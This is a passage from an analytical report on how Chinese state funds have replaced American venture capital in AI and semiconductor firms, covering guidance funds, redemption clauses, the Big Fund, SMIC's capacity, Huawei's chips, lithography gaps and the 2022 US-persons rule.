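Estimates for AI alone differ so much that only the trend is usable. In *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market*, Tng (2026) finds that rounds with foreign investors made up 9 to 10 percent of AI deal value at the peak, 3.7 percent in 2023 and 7.1 percent in 2025. CSET's figure for American investors alone was 37 percent. The gap is probably largely due to CSET classifying firms like Sequoia China differently. The foreign share for 2026 was 21.6 percent through mid-April, but that amounts to about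 eight deals worth some $2 billion.

### The recovery of 2026

Chinese venture investment has since rebounded. Companies raised 424.8 billion yuan (about $63 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, up 74.3 percent from a year earlier, according to Caijing's *第三季度创投市场量额齐升 单季投融资超4000亿元* (2026). The quarterly average in 2021, the record year, was about 374 billion yuan. Much of the growth came from AI. AI and robotics companies raised more than 400 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, up 212 percent, according to state television figures cited in TMTPost's *前三季度中国股权投资市场投资超9300亿元，AI与机器人领域投资暴涨超200%*.

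Fundraising, the money that investors promise to funds, has also grown. Caixin Global's *Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China's Venture Ecosystem* (2026) puts it at 1.05 trillion yuan ($156 billion) for the first half of 2026, almost 50 percent more than a year earlier. Funds invested 565.4 billion yuan in the same period, a little over half as much. Some gap is normal because funds invest what they raise over several years, but Chinese funds as a group are clearly not short of money.

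The state is behind much of this investment. In the third quarter, investors with state ties took part in 1,789 of 3,566 deals, the first time their share passed half. State-backed managers make up just over a third of equity fund managers but handle 71 percent of the capital. Wang reports that state-owned capital supplied 82 percent of the new money from limited partners in 2024.

But the state's share can rise even when the state invests no more than before. If the state provides 20 billion yuan of a 100 billion yuan market and other investors cut their 80 billion to 20 billion, the state's share rises from 20 to 50 percent. This is roughly what happened until 2024, while the market was shrinking. The 2026 figures are better evidence of replacement because the total also grew.

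Even so, American policy may not be why the state invests. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) shows that state venture investment has grown rapidly since 2014, gradually overtaking the growth of private venture investment, and links the shift to a reform of the budget law. This rapid growth began years before foreign investors left in large numbers, so some of the state money that now seems to replace theirs would have come anyway.

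### From the ministry to the company

A guidance fund's money usually passes through several intermediaries. Wang describes how this works for a national venture capital guidance fund that China's planning agency and finance ministry launched in 2025 with 100 billion yuan ($14 billion).

1. The ministry's money goes into a national fund company.
2. The national company puts it into three regional funds, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta, with about 30 to 47 billion yuan each.
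3. The regional funds invest in smaller funds, which private venture firms typically run.
4. The private managers choose companies and buy their shares.

Other investors add money along the way, so a small sum from the central government is supposed to attract a much larger one. The 2025 fund is meant to mobilise a trillion yuan over its lifetime, ten times its own size. In a hypothetical chain with the same ratio, the national company puts 100 million yuan into a regional fund of 300 million, which puts all 300 million into a private manager's fund of 1 billion. Companies can then receive up to 1 billion yuan, a tenth of it from the central government.

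In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced state funds' investments through up to four layers of ownership and found that 73 percent of the money went through other funds before it reached a company.

Each layer adds its own demands. The national funds have a nominal horizon of 15 to 20 years and favor investment in the sectors Beijing has chosen. Local officials change posts every three to five years, so they want visible progress before their next review. They often require a fund to invest a multiple of the government's contribution in local companies, a practice known as *fantou* (reinvestment).

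This can leave a manager with little choice. Suppose three cities each put 200 million yuan into a fund of 1 billion and each demand 1.5 times that sum in local investment. The manager has to invest 900 million yuan in the three cities, which leaves 100 million for the best company anywhere else. A company from outside the three cities may get some of the 900 million by promising to open an office or factory in one of them, whether or not it needs one.

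Beijing has tried to loosen these requirements. According to Caixin Global, local governments are phasing out the reinvestment multiples and will judge funds more broadly, for example by the supply chains and engineers they attract. An analyst quoted by Caijing in November 2026 said state investors were still asking for reinvestment and for the right to sell their shares back. State investors may also interfere in individual deals. According to Wang, some want to approve every decision a manager makes, and some veto or pick companies.

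### Redemption clauses

Private fund managers have to repay their own investors, and Chinese funds have shorter lives than Western ones. When few companies can list on a stock exchange, managers protect themselves with a redemption clause, which requires a company to buy back an investor's stake if it misses a target. Wang reports that over 80 percent of Chinese venture and private equity deals contain one. The founder is personally liable for the buyback in about two thirds of cases.

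Suppose an investor pays 100 million yuan for a tenth of an AI company, which agrees to list within five years or buy the shares back with 8 percent simple interest a year. If the company fails to list, it owes 140 million yuan, probably at a time when it has little cash. The investor can then pursue the founder's savings. Shareholders normally bear the risk that a company fails, but here the founder bears much of it, so the investment works more like a loan.

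Investors have begun to enforce these buyback clauses aggressively, and founders who cannot pay may end up on a national blacklist of debtors. Under guidance from the Supreme People's Court, investors must use a buyback right within six months of its being triggered. This makes it riskier for a patient investor to wait, especially if other investors in the same company are already asking for their money. As a result, money with a 20-year horizon can reach the company with a deadline of three to five years.

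The harm from redemption clauses comes only partly from replacing foreign investors with the state. Axios noted that both dollar and yuan funds had long had these clauses, and that they used to extend the deadlines. The clauses became more dangerous partly because companies could not list. Four Chinese AI model and chip companies listed in Hong Kong within eight days in January 2026, according to Tng, so a listing deadline is probably less of a threat to a leading laboratory today than it was in 2024.

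### What the trillions consist of

Wang puts the capital committed to China's state funds at 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) at the end of 2024, based on a count by Zero2IPO. Committed capital is the money investors have promised, while paid-in capital is the money the funds have received. A fund with commitments of 10 billion yuan may have 3 billion in its account and call for the rest as it finds deals. Some of the rest may never arrive if a city that promised money runs short.

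The total also includes funds for public-private infrastructure projects. Excluding those, the funds had secured commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan, or 62 percent of their 10.39 trillion yuan target. Older estimates often give only the target, which *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* puts at 10.18 trillion yuan for the end of 2021.

The total may also count some money twice, because it adds up the registered capital of each fund. In the hypothetical chain above, the national company holds 100 million yuan and the regional fund 300 million, of which 100 million came from the national company. If both count as guidance funds, the total is 400 million yuan, although only 300 million is available to invest.

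None of these totals can be compared directly with the foreign money that left each year. The 7.7 trillion yuan built up over two decades, covers every industry, and was partly spent long before American investors withdrew. Whether the funds replace foreign money depends on how much they invest in a given year beyond what they would have invested anyway.

### What state funds did during the trade war

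Nobody seems to have measured how state funds reacted to the outbound investment rule. The closest evidence concerns the tariffs that the United States placed on Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019. *Coming to the Rescue* (Chen, Gong and Li, 2022) studied 5,518 yuan funds that had invested in manufacturing, and classed a fund as state-backed if the government held at least 20 percent of it.

They measured each industry's exposure by dividing the tariff burden on its exports to the United States by its total exports. If an industry exports $100 billion of goods, $20 billion of them to the United States at a tariff of 25 percent, its exposure is 5 percent. They then split the industries at the median. The more exposed half included cars, electrical equipment and computers, and the less exposed half included food and textiles. They used difference-in-differences to measure how much the probability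 of a fund investing in a given quarter fell in the more exposed half relative to the less exposed half.

The probability fell by 2.3 to 2.4 percentage points for private funds, compared with an average of 2.6 percent, and by 0.7 points for state-backed funds, compared with an average of 3.7 percent. These figures are from the paper's introduction. The detailed results are slightly smaller, at 2.08 to 2.24 points for private funds and 0.34 to 0.57 for state-backed funds, and the state-backed estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Investment in the two groups of industries had moved in parallel before the tariffs, as the method requires.

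Chen and colleagues conclude that the state-backed funds stayed because they were following policy more than profit. Their prospects were no better than those of private investors. The chance that a company would list fell by about 2.5 percentage points in the exposed industries, nearly as much as the average listing rate, and the drop was similar for companies with state and private investors.

But a state fund that stays in an industry replaces departing investors' money only if it invests more than before. If private investors withdraw 100 million yuan and a state fund keeps investing its usual 50 million, companies have 100 million less, and *s* in the formula for lost money is zero. State funds did replace some of the money in later funding rounds, where exposed companies with more patents became more likely to get state money. A company that had doubled its patent applications was about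 3.6 percentage points more likely to receive it. However, state funds took part in fewer first rounds, so they did more for companies with a track record than for new ones.

Renmin University of China's *RUC School of Economics lecturer publishes collaborative paper in JDE* (2025) summarizes the version published in 2025 and reports the same pattern. It also reports that exposed start-ups produced more patents where state funds had been more active before the tariffs. In the 2022 draft, most of that effect was among companies with private investors. Chen and colleagues think these companies were competing for state money. Places with active state funds may also have helped inventors in other ways, so the funds may not explain all of the effect.

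Tariffs are an imperfect stand-in for a ban on American capital because they make the company itself less attractive. A carmaker that loses American customers has lower expected profits, so every private investor has a reason to stay away. A ban removes American investors but leaves the company's customers, so other private investors may still be willing to buy in, perhaps at a lower share price. In this respect, the study probably understates how easily China could replace American money.

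The sample also leaves out most of the relevant investors and companies, including dollar funds, the investment arms of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and software laboratories. It does include manufacturers, but a state fund that keeps investing in a machine-tool maker with 50 patents may not know how to judge an AI laboratory that has none.

### State money in AI companies

Beraja and colleagues found that state venture funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023. AI received 23 percent of the state funds' total investment, close to its 21 percent share of private funds' investment. The 1,863 state funds in the data had total capital of $912 billion.

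The researchers defined AI broadly. They searched company registrations for terms such as robotics, automation and big data, and found 1.4 million AI companies. This probably explains why their total for state funds alone, $184 billion, is higher than the $110 billion CSET counted from all investors between 2015 and 2021. The state-funded companies received about $19 million each on average, so most were nothing like a laboratory that trains large models.

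State funds chose weaker companies than private funds, whose picks had produced about three times as much software before the investment. Afterwards the state-backed companies grew faster, increasing their output by around 500 percent by the end of 2023. Part of this faster growth may reflect their lower starting point. For example, a company that goes from 2 programs to 12 grows by 500 percent, while one that goes from 6 to 30 grows by 400 percent but adds more than twice as many programs. The companies with private investors still had higher total output.

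These comparisons also cannot separate the effect of the money from the funds' skill at choosing companies, and the same problem arose with American investors. Counting programs does not measure their quality. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* says it is unclear whether the innovation was worth the money.

The paper is more useful on the certification effect, in which state backing makes a company more credible to private investors. Of the 4,115 AI companies that received both state and private money, about 71 percent received state money first. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a state fund had chosen the company and invested directly than when the state's money had come through another fund. This suggests that the government's choice mattered more to them than its money, particularly when the company had little software to show.

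Government investment can make a start-up more credible to Chinese investors, as Sequoia's backing once did. But investors may take it more as a sign that the company will get public contracts and avoid trouble with regulators than as a judgement of its technology. It is also unlikely to help the company sell to American customers, who may not want to buy from a company partly owned by the Chinese government.

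Geography also limits how far state money replaces foreign money. Private funds cluster in rich coastal provinces, while state funds are spread more evenly, and poorer provinces have a larger share of state funds than of AI companies. State funds therefore provide capital in places that foreign venture firms mostly ignored. This may be good policy, but it does not replace American investors in Beijing or Shanghai.

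### What fund managers think of state money

In *Investing with the Government*, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023) asked whether private investors want the state's money. In late 2019, they recruited 688 Chinese fund managers for a field experiment with Zero2IPO. Each manager rated 20 hypothetical investors (limited partners) on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly varied the hypothetical investors' size, location, government ties and other traits so that they could separate the effect of government ties from that of the other traits. To encourage honest answers, Zero2IPO promised to use the ratings to introduce the managers to real investors.

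Government ties lowered an investor's rating by 0.114 points, a small effect next to the average rating of 6.4. By the paper's rough conversion, an average manager would give up nearly $70 million of investment to avoid such ties. The effect varied widely. Ties to the central government lowered the rating most, by about 0.33 points, while managers showed no dislike of ties to local governments, which can help with permits and taxes. Private managers with the best records minded government investors most, and government-owned managers did not mind them. In follow-up surveys, managers complained mainly about political interference in their decisions.

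The paper's result is about fund managers, but it calls them "firms", so readers sometimes take the result to be about start-ups. Founders might feel differently from managers, for instance because a state investor can help with land or public contracts. The result still matters for founders because managers choose and advise the companies. If the best managers avoid state money, that money tends to go to worse ones. Median annual returns were 23 percent for government-owned managers and 31 percent for private ones, although such figures are incomplete.

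Managers had more alternatives at the time of the experiment than they have had since. A dislike worth $70 million can lead a manager to choose an American endowment over a ministry, but if only the ministry offers money, most managers will presumably accept it and put up with the interference. In a parallel survey of 312 limited partners, respondents also strongly preferred managers who already had government investors. Taking state money may therefore help a manager attract other Chinese money, which fits what Beraja and colleagues found for companies.

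### Whether the waste matters

Wang argues that this system works despite its faults. When Beijing names a priority, local governments, private funds and founders rush into the same industry. Too many companies make the same product, prices collapse and most companies fail. The survivors can sell at prices low enough to win customers abroad. About 500 electric-vehicle companies appeared between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 of them later closed. In 2025 BYD, one of the survivors, sold 38 percent more battery-electric cars than Tesla.

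AI seems to be following a similar path. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023. Competition among them cut the price of using a model by more than 90 percent, and models were used nearly five times as much on China's public clouds in the first half of 2025 as in all of 2024. About 80,000 AI companies dissolved within two years, and many new data centres stood idle or ran at 20 to 30 percent of capacity. Wang concludes that the outbound investment rule may slow China slightly but will not change the outcome, because the supply of funding is "not the binding constraint". Wang argues that countries that want to hold Chinese AI companies back should limit those companies' access to foreign markets instead.

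This fits the evidence well in areas that Beijing has named as priorities. An industry with too many similar companies doesn't need more investors, and in 2026 Chinese funds raised much more than they invested. It is less clear that state funds deserve the credit for the successes. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were major competitors in the price war over language models, and they can pay for their models from their own profits.

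Electric cars are also an unusually favourable example. The state has financed many industries, and judging its funding by the successes makes it look more reliable than it is. An extra car company can buy batteries and machines in China, but an extra AI laboratory competes for advanced chips that the United States restricts. The empty data centres show that Chinese investors could pay for buildings and equipment, but not that a laboratory could get the chips it wanted.

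Some companies may be short of money even if the industry as a whole has a surplus. Caixin Global describes a dumbbell-shaped market, with plenty of money for very young companies and famous AI companies but little for those in between that need capital to grow. Caijing counted 43 deals of more than a billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, which made up 45.8 percent of the total invested. Wang may be right about the industry even if some promising companies in the middle fail for lack of funds.

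Wang concedes in a footnote that the rule also targets the standing, advice and contacts that come with American money, and that it still cuts these off. The overcapacity argument therefore does little to rebut the part of the American case that concerns know-how.

### How much was replaced

China has replaced the amount of foreign money, but it took years. By Tng's count, AI companies raised $23.3 billion in 2021, $7.8 billion in 2023 and only $10.5 billion in 2025. Chinese laboratories therefore began building large language models when venture money was scarce. The best-known ones still raised it. Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Baichuan each raised between $650 million and $1 billion in single rounds in 2024, so the shortage must have mostly affected others.

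As of 2026, Chinese money has probably fully replaced what foreigners invested before they left, but nobody knows whether it matches what Americans would be investing now if they could. American investors have put enormous sums into AI companies at home and would surely have wanted shares in the leading Chinese ones. The Chinese state has also added targeted funds, including a 60 billion yuan national AI fund, which has since bought a stake in DeepSeek, and a separate semiconductor fund.

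### How good the replacement is

The new money is of lower quality, at least for companies that investors find hard to judge. Navas and Gao describe dollar funds as more active in young companies that need a lot of money before anyone can tell whether they will make any. Yuan funds have preferred slower, steadier businesses. Backing from a well-known dollar fund also gave a company instant credibility with foreign investors and made it easier to bring them in later or list outside China. That helps a company that wants foreign shareholders, though it matters little for selling software to a Chinese bank.

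According to Tng, early-stage AI investment fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, a much steeper fall than in later stages. Beijing has since told guidance funds to invest "early, small and in hard tech", and a lot of money has gone into first rounds. Caixin Global reports that much of it goes into the same AI and hard-technology deals that other investors want. Guidance funds, which were supposed to take risks that private investors avoid, now bid up the prices of companies those investors already like.

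State funds may also discourage people from starting companies. ECGI's *The Hidden Tradeoff in Public Venture Capital* describes Isabelle Zhang's study of 280 Chinese cities over 20 years, which found that state venture funds raised early-stage investment but appeared to reduce the number of new firms. One possible reason is that the funds crowd out entrepreneurs in industries the state does not favour. The state favours AI, so the drop in new firms is probably mostly in other industries.

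The larger risk for AI is the loss of independent managers. Guidance funds rely on private venture firms to choose companies, and those firms employ many of the people who learned the business from Americans. In June 2026, as China tightened its rules for private funds, no new venture or private equity managers registered, a first in the registration system's 12 years. In the first half of the year, 18 managers left the register for each one that joined. Teams backed by a state company or large industrial group register more easily. An experienced investor who leaves HongShan to start a firm today may therefore find it very hard to get permission to invest, even if it is easy to raise money from a city government.

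## The Big Fund: ample money for chips, scarce tools and expertise

The Chinese state has tried hardest to replace foreign money in the semiconductor industry, where a single factory can cost tens of billions of dollars. It has done this mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which began in 2014. The chip industry also lost foreign know-how more abruptly than AI has, because in October 2022 Washington barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories. The industry therefore offers evidence on both what plentiful state money can do and what happens when foreign experts leave.

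### Owners and phases

The Big Fund consists of three state funds. According to Asia Financial, the first, set up in 2014, had 138.7 billion yuan ($20.5 billion), and the second, set up in 2019, had 204 billion. The third, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), slightly more than the first two combined.

TechNode (2024) reports that the third fund has 19 shareholders. The largest are the finance ministry, with 17.4 percent, and an arm of the China Development Bank, with 10.5 percent. The ministry's share is 60 billion yuan, according to The Star's *China sets up third fund with US$47.5bil to boost semiconductor sector* (2024), which also lists five big state banks among the owners.

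The fund buys shares in companies instead of giving them grants. If it pays 10 billion yuan for shares in a chipmaker and the company doubles in value, the fund can sell them for 20 billion and invest the proceeds elsewhere, whereas a grant would have brought it nothing. The company owes no interest on the money, which helps when a new factory takes years to earn anything. In *China's Big Fund 3.0*, Lee describes the first phase as a move away from plain state support towards a more market-driven approach.

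More than 67 percent of the money went to foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, according to the South China Morning Post. The main foundries are SMIC and its smaller rival Hua Hong. TechNode (2023) also lists the memory-chip maker YMTC and the phone-chip designer Unisoc among the recipients of the first phase. In 2015, the fund bought a stake in AMEC, the toolmaker that Walden International's founder had advised.

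### From American investors to the finance ministry

SMIC had no such fund when it started. Jiang, Pan and Deng, in *Biden’s decree zaps lucrative investments in China’s chip and AI sectors*, think it most likely could not have set up its first plant, outside Shanghai in the early 2000s, without American investors such as Walden and Goldman Sachs. This is the journalists' judgement about what would have happened otherwise, and they do not say how much the Americans invested. But it is plausible, and it suggests that a ban on American investment 25 years ago could have delayed the Chinese chip industry by years.

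A ban today removes a much smaller part of the industry's money. The Big Fund's third phase alone is larger than the full value of all the AI funding rounds with an American investor that CSET counted between 2015 and 2021 ($40.2 billion). This compares chip funding with AI funding, but it gives an idea of the scale.

The first two phases of the Big Fund shouldn't be counted as substitution, because Americans could still invest freely when Beijing launched them, so the state was adding to their money. The third phase is more likely to be substitution. Fortune (2024) suggests that Washington's widening effort to hold back Chinese chips may have moved Beijing to invest more. If so, American pressure brought in more money than it took away, and *s* exceeds 1 in the formula for lost money.

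Some of the investors whom Jiang and colleagues cite say yuan funds cannot replace dollar funds, which wait longer for returns and accept more risk. That objection applies better to venture funds with short lives and buyback clauses than to the Big Fund, because its backers, the finance ministry and the state banks, can wait as long as Beijing wants them to. A chip start-up that the Big Fund does not back may still have been hurt by the loss of dollar funding.

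### What the money bought

Local companies' share of the Chinese market for integrated circuits barely rose at first, from 15.1 percent when the Big Fund began to 15.7 percent in 2019, according to figures from the research firm IC Insights in the South China Morning Post. Chinese factories made 484.3 billion chips in 2025, up from 108.7 billion in 2015, according to Wang (2026), in *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*. These totals count a cheap washing machine chip the same as an AI processor, so they are a poor measure of advanced production.

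SMIC is the clearest success. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company had its first $3 billion quarter in the spring of 2026 and ran its factories at 93.7 percent of capacity. Revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $3.19 billion, and 90.8 percent of it came from China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). SMIC still could not pay for its expansion alone. Its second-quarter net profit was $479 million, or about $1.9 billion a year at that rate, which is a small part of the price of an advanced factory.

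Huawei, the phone and network company that also designs China's leading AI chips, took about three years to replace a foreign supplier. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in contract chipmaking, made Huawei's phone processors until export controls stopped it in late 2020. Huawei then had to use American chips that worked only on older 4G networks. In late 2023, SemiAnalysis recounts, it returned with a processor of its own, made by the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. SMIC's process was still a generation older than the TSMC process Huawei had lost.

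Chipmakers name their process generations in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors fit on the same area. SMIC is now at 7 nanometres and moving towards 5, but estimates of how much it makes differ widely. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, puts the output of all Chinese factories at these levels below 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into chips), presumably a month. China reportedly aims to reach 100,000 within one to two years. In 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC alone would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year and 60,000 in 2026, and called the estimate conservative.

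The difference between capacity and output can hardly explain the whole gap. If both figures were right, SMIC would be leaving more than half of its advanced capacity idle while customers wait for it. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's advanced capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill. Hua Hong has reportedly begun 7-nanometre production too, but heise online, in *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, expects it to produce only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

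The research group Epoch AI compares Huawei's AI chips with Nvidia's. To add up chips with different computing power, it converts them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

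Huawei produces about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4 percent as much computing power. Even these figures overstate what Chinese industry can make on its own, since a teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found processor parts from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

Memory is now the main shortage. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips, and Washington restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Huawei has enough buyers. It expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. More money would let Huawei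 outbid other Chinese companies for memory, but would add little to China's total supply this year.

### Corruption and failed ventures

A good deal of the state's money went to waste. Caixin's *Five Things to Know About China’s Scandal-Struck Chip Industry ‘Big Fund’* (2022) reports that, over about a month in the summer of 2022, the authorities began investigating at least six current and former executives of the Big Fund and its manager, Sino IC Capital. They included Ding Wenwu, the fund's president, and Lu Jun, who had run Sino IC Capital from 2014 to 2020. The Communist Party later expelled Lu.

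The former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group that the Big Fund had backed, also came under investigation. Unigroup had borrowed heavily to buy other companies and defaulted in 2020. Its debts exceeded 200 billion yuan, more than the Big Fund raised in its first phase.

Local governments did worse in at least one case. Wuhan Hongxin (HSMC), a chipmaker backed by the city of Wuhan, collapsed before it made any chips. Arnold cited its "spectacular implosion" in 2021 as one of a string of failures. Arnold writes that local sponsors of state funds often rely on inexperienced officials or on managers with poor incentives. Such people are badly placed to tell a sound chip project from a bad one, so the city had money but lacked a good investor's judgement.

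A private fund with this record would struggle to raise money again. The state replaced Ding with an official from the industry ministry and then raised the largest phase yet, which Caixin (2024) describes as a reset after the investigations. Because the state is willing to absorb losses, its money is a durable but expensive substitute for foreign money.

### The machines that are not for sale

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on wafers. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them commercially. In 2019 Washington persuaded the Dutch government to cancel the licence to export EUV equipment to SMIC. Arnold put the price of a high-end lithography machine at about $170 million in 2021. At that price, the third phase of the Big Fund would pay for about 280 of them, but China cannot buy any.

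SMIC uses older machines that print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. This light prints less finely, so SMIC must build the densest layers from several exposures, a method called multipatterning. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres this decade.

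An official Chinese roadmap from 2015 set targets of building domestic immersion DUV lithography machines, the best kind of DUV, before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. Production of the immersion DUV machines began only in July 2026 (Li 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). The plan is to make five a year, compared with ASML's 130 (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*).

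The leading Chinese lithography machine also depends on German lenses. Zeiss, which makes them, says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so it is unclear how the Chinese company got them. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, cites a Financial Times report that Huawei now coordinates the whole effort. Huawei invests in the suppliers and helps them get their machines into factories such as SMIC's. For years China had ambitions and scattered suppliers, but no company with enough influence to make a factory commit to an unproven machine. A chipmaker that tries one risks ruining its production, and buying shares in the toolmaker does not remove that risk.

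EUV is much further away. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source and said that 90 percent of its parts were Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that it is three to five years from mass production, and the light source is only one component of an EUV machine. The experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable machine within ten years. One of them noted that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that prototypes attract more funding. Well-funded projects can therefore announce progress long before they have a working machine.

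State money has worked better for other tools. AMEC's machines for etching circuits into wafers are good enough for 5-nanometre production. Its revenue rose 43.9 percent in the first half of 2025, to about 5 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026). But Chinese toolmakers together supplied only 9.6 percent of the equipment that factories in China bought in 2023 by CSIS's count, or 15 percent by another estimate. Nearly all the equipment they supplied was for older kinds of chips. CSIS attributes the differences between types of tool mostly to how hard each technology is.

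The Big Fund's money and the fear of being cut off from American technology probably reinforced each other in driving this growth. CSIS found that research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the American controls. In 2019, when no significant export controls applied to it, YMTC had more than 800 people from its own staff and its suppliers working to remove American technology.

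Investment may also ease the memory shortage. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as those makers expand. By then the main constraint will start to shift from memory to the weakness of Huawei's individual chips. Abundant capital has not ended the equipment shortage, but the shortage would be worse without the years of domestic replacement it has funded.

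### Why skill matters in a chip factory

A factory with the right machines still needs people who can make them work well. Tiny defects ruin some of the chips on every wafer, and a large chip is more likely to contain one. In a standard approximation,

share of working chips = e^(−A × D),

where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D the number of defects per square centimetre. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei reduced the main processor parts in its AI chips from about 6.65 to 4 square centimetres.

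Suppose a factory has 0.2 defects per square centimetre. About 26 percent of the larger parts and 45 percent of the smaller ones work. If experienced engineers halve the number of defects, 67 percent of the smaller parts work, so the same machines produce about 50 percent more good ones. A factory without those engineers could match this by spending more to process about 50 percent more wafers, but only if it could buy the machines to do so.

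Much of the skill came from abroad. Foreign equipment companies trained their Chinese customers, helped them plan factories and solved problems on the production line, according to CSIS. Industry sources told CSIS that the equipment companies sometimes did contract research on advanced processes. AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin, worked in Silicon Valley for two decades before he returned to Shanghai in 2004 with 15 engineers.

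### The 2022 rule on American staff

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced new export controls on chips and chipmaking tools. It also barred "US persons" from supporting the development or production of chips at certain advanced Chinese factories without a licence. The term covers citizens, permanent residents and anyone living in the United States. The restrictions took effect in stages over the following days, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

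The 2022 rule is a harsher test of denying know-how than the outbound investment rule. It affected people who ran the companies, did the research or repaired the machines, whereas an investor offers advice, such as whom to hire. If those people's departure did little lasting harm, losing an investor's advice should do even less. But if it did great harm, that would prove little about the effect of losing investors.

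Many of the people at risk were senior. In *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle*, Cao found dozens of US citizens in the published profiles of executives at listed Chinese chip companies. Gordon (2022), in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms*, thought the rule could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives across the industry.

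YMTC seems to have suffered the most visible disruption. It asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave. In The Asia Business Daily's *US Export Controls Leave No Choice*, a senior engineer said some of them had been key to its breakthroughs in memory production. Its longtime chief executive, Simon Yang, who held a US passport, had stepped down shortly before the announcement, reportedly because of growing American pressure. TelecomLead's *China’s YMTC asks US employees to leave due to chip export restrictions* noted that nobody knew how many people the company would lose.

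The toolmaker Naura told its American engineers to stop research and development. Engineers from the equipment suppliers KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron began to leave Chinese factories within days, according to a Taiwanese report that Asia Times cites. A market research firm quoted in Semiconductor Digest spoke of "mass withdrawals" of American workers, but gave no total.

Some companies may have gone further than the law required. Thubron's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working* reports that the Commerce Department later explained that Americans could keep doing administrative and clerical work but needed a licence to ship or service equipment for advanced factories. Chinese chip production had a record monthly fall in August, two months before the rule, though Thubron took the fall as a sign that the restrictions were working.

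AMEC, a Chinese chip toolmaker, is the best-documented case of lost expertise. It said in October 2022 that its research, production and sales were normal, according to the South China Morning Post's *China chip tool firm AMEC says its business is ‘operating as normal’*. American directors then resigned from its board, including Du Zhiyou, who had helped run the company since 2004. Two more executives left later, reducing the core technical team from nine to seven, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements*.

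Yin stayed and changed his citizenship instead. AMEC's annual report for 2022 listed him as American, and the one for 2024 listed him as Chinese. Any rule that depends on citizenship has this weakness, because experts can give up their citizenship to keep their jobs.

### How much harm the departures did

The evidence is very thin. Most of it is press reports from October and November 2022, when companies were still working out what the rule meant, and several of those reports repeat the same Financial Times story. We can learn from them who left, but not how long production or research suffered. Apart from Yin's change of nationality and the smaller team at AMEC, there is almost nothing on how the companies replaced the people they lost. YMTC's yields before and after October 2022 would be far more useful, but the company has little reason to publish them.

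It is also hard to tell whether any later shortfall in YMTC's output came from losing people or losing machines, because Washington restricted both in the same announcement and American suppliers stopped delivering equipment as their engineers left. CSIS judges that American controls reversed progress in memory manufacturing, at least for a time, but does not single out the staff rule.

The controls that drove away AMEC's American managers also kept American competitors from selling some equipment to advanced Chinese factories, which sent customers to AMEC. Its sales could rise even if its research slowed, so its rapid growth does not show that it could do without those managers.

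Industry-wide data are also ambiguous. Revenue and research spending at Chinese toolmakers still grew fast after 2022, but somewhat more slowly than before. CSIS offers the loss of foreign expertise as one plausible explanation. Another is that Chinese factories bought fewer domestic machines because they were stockpiling foreign ones before the next round of controls.

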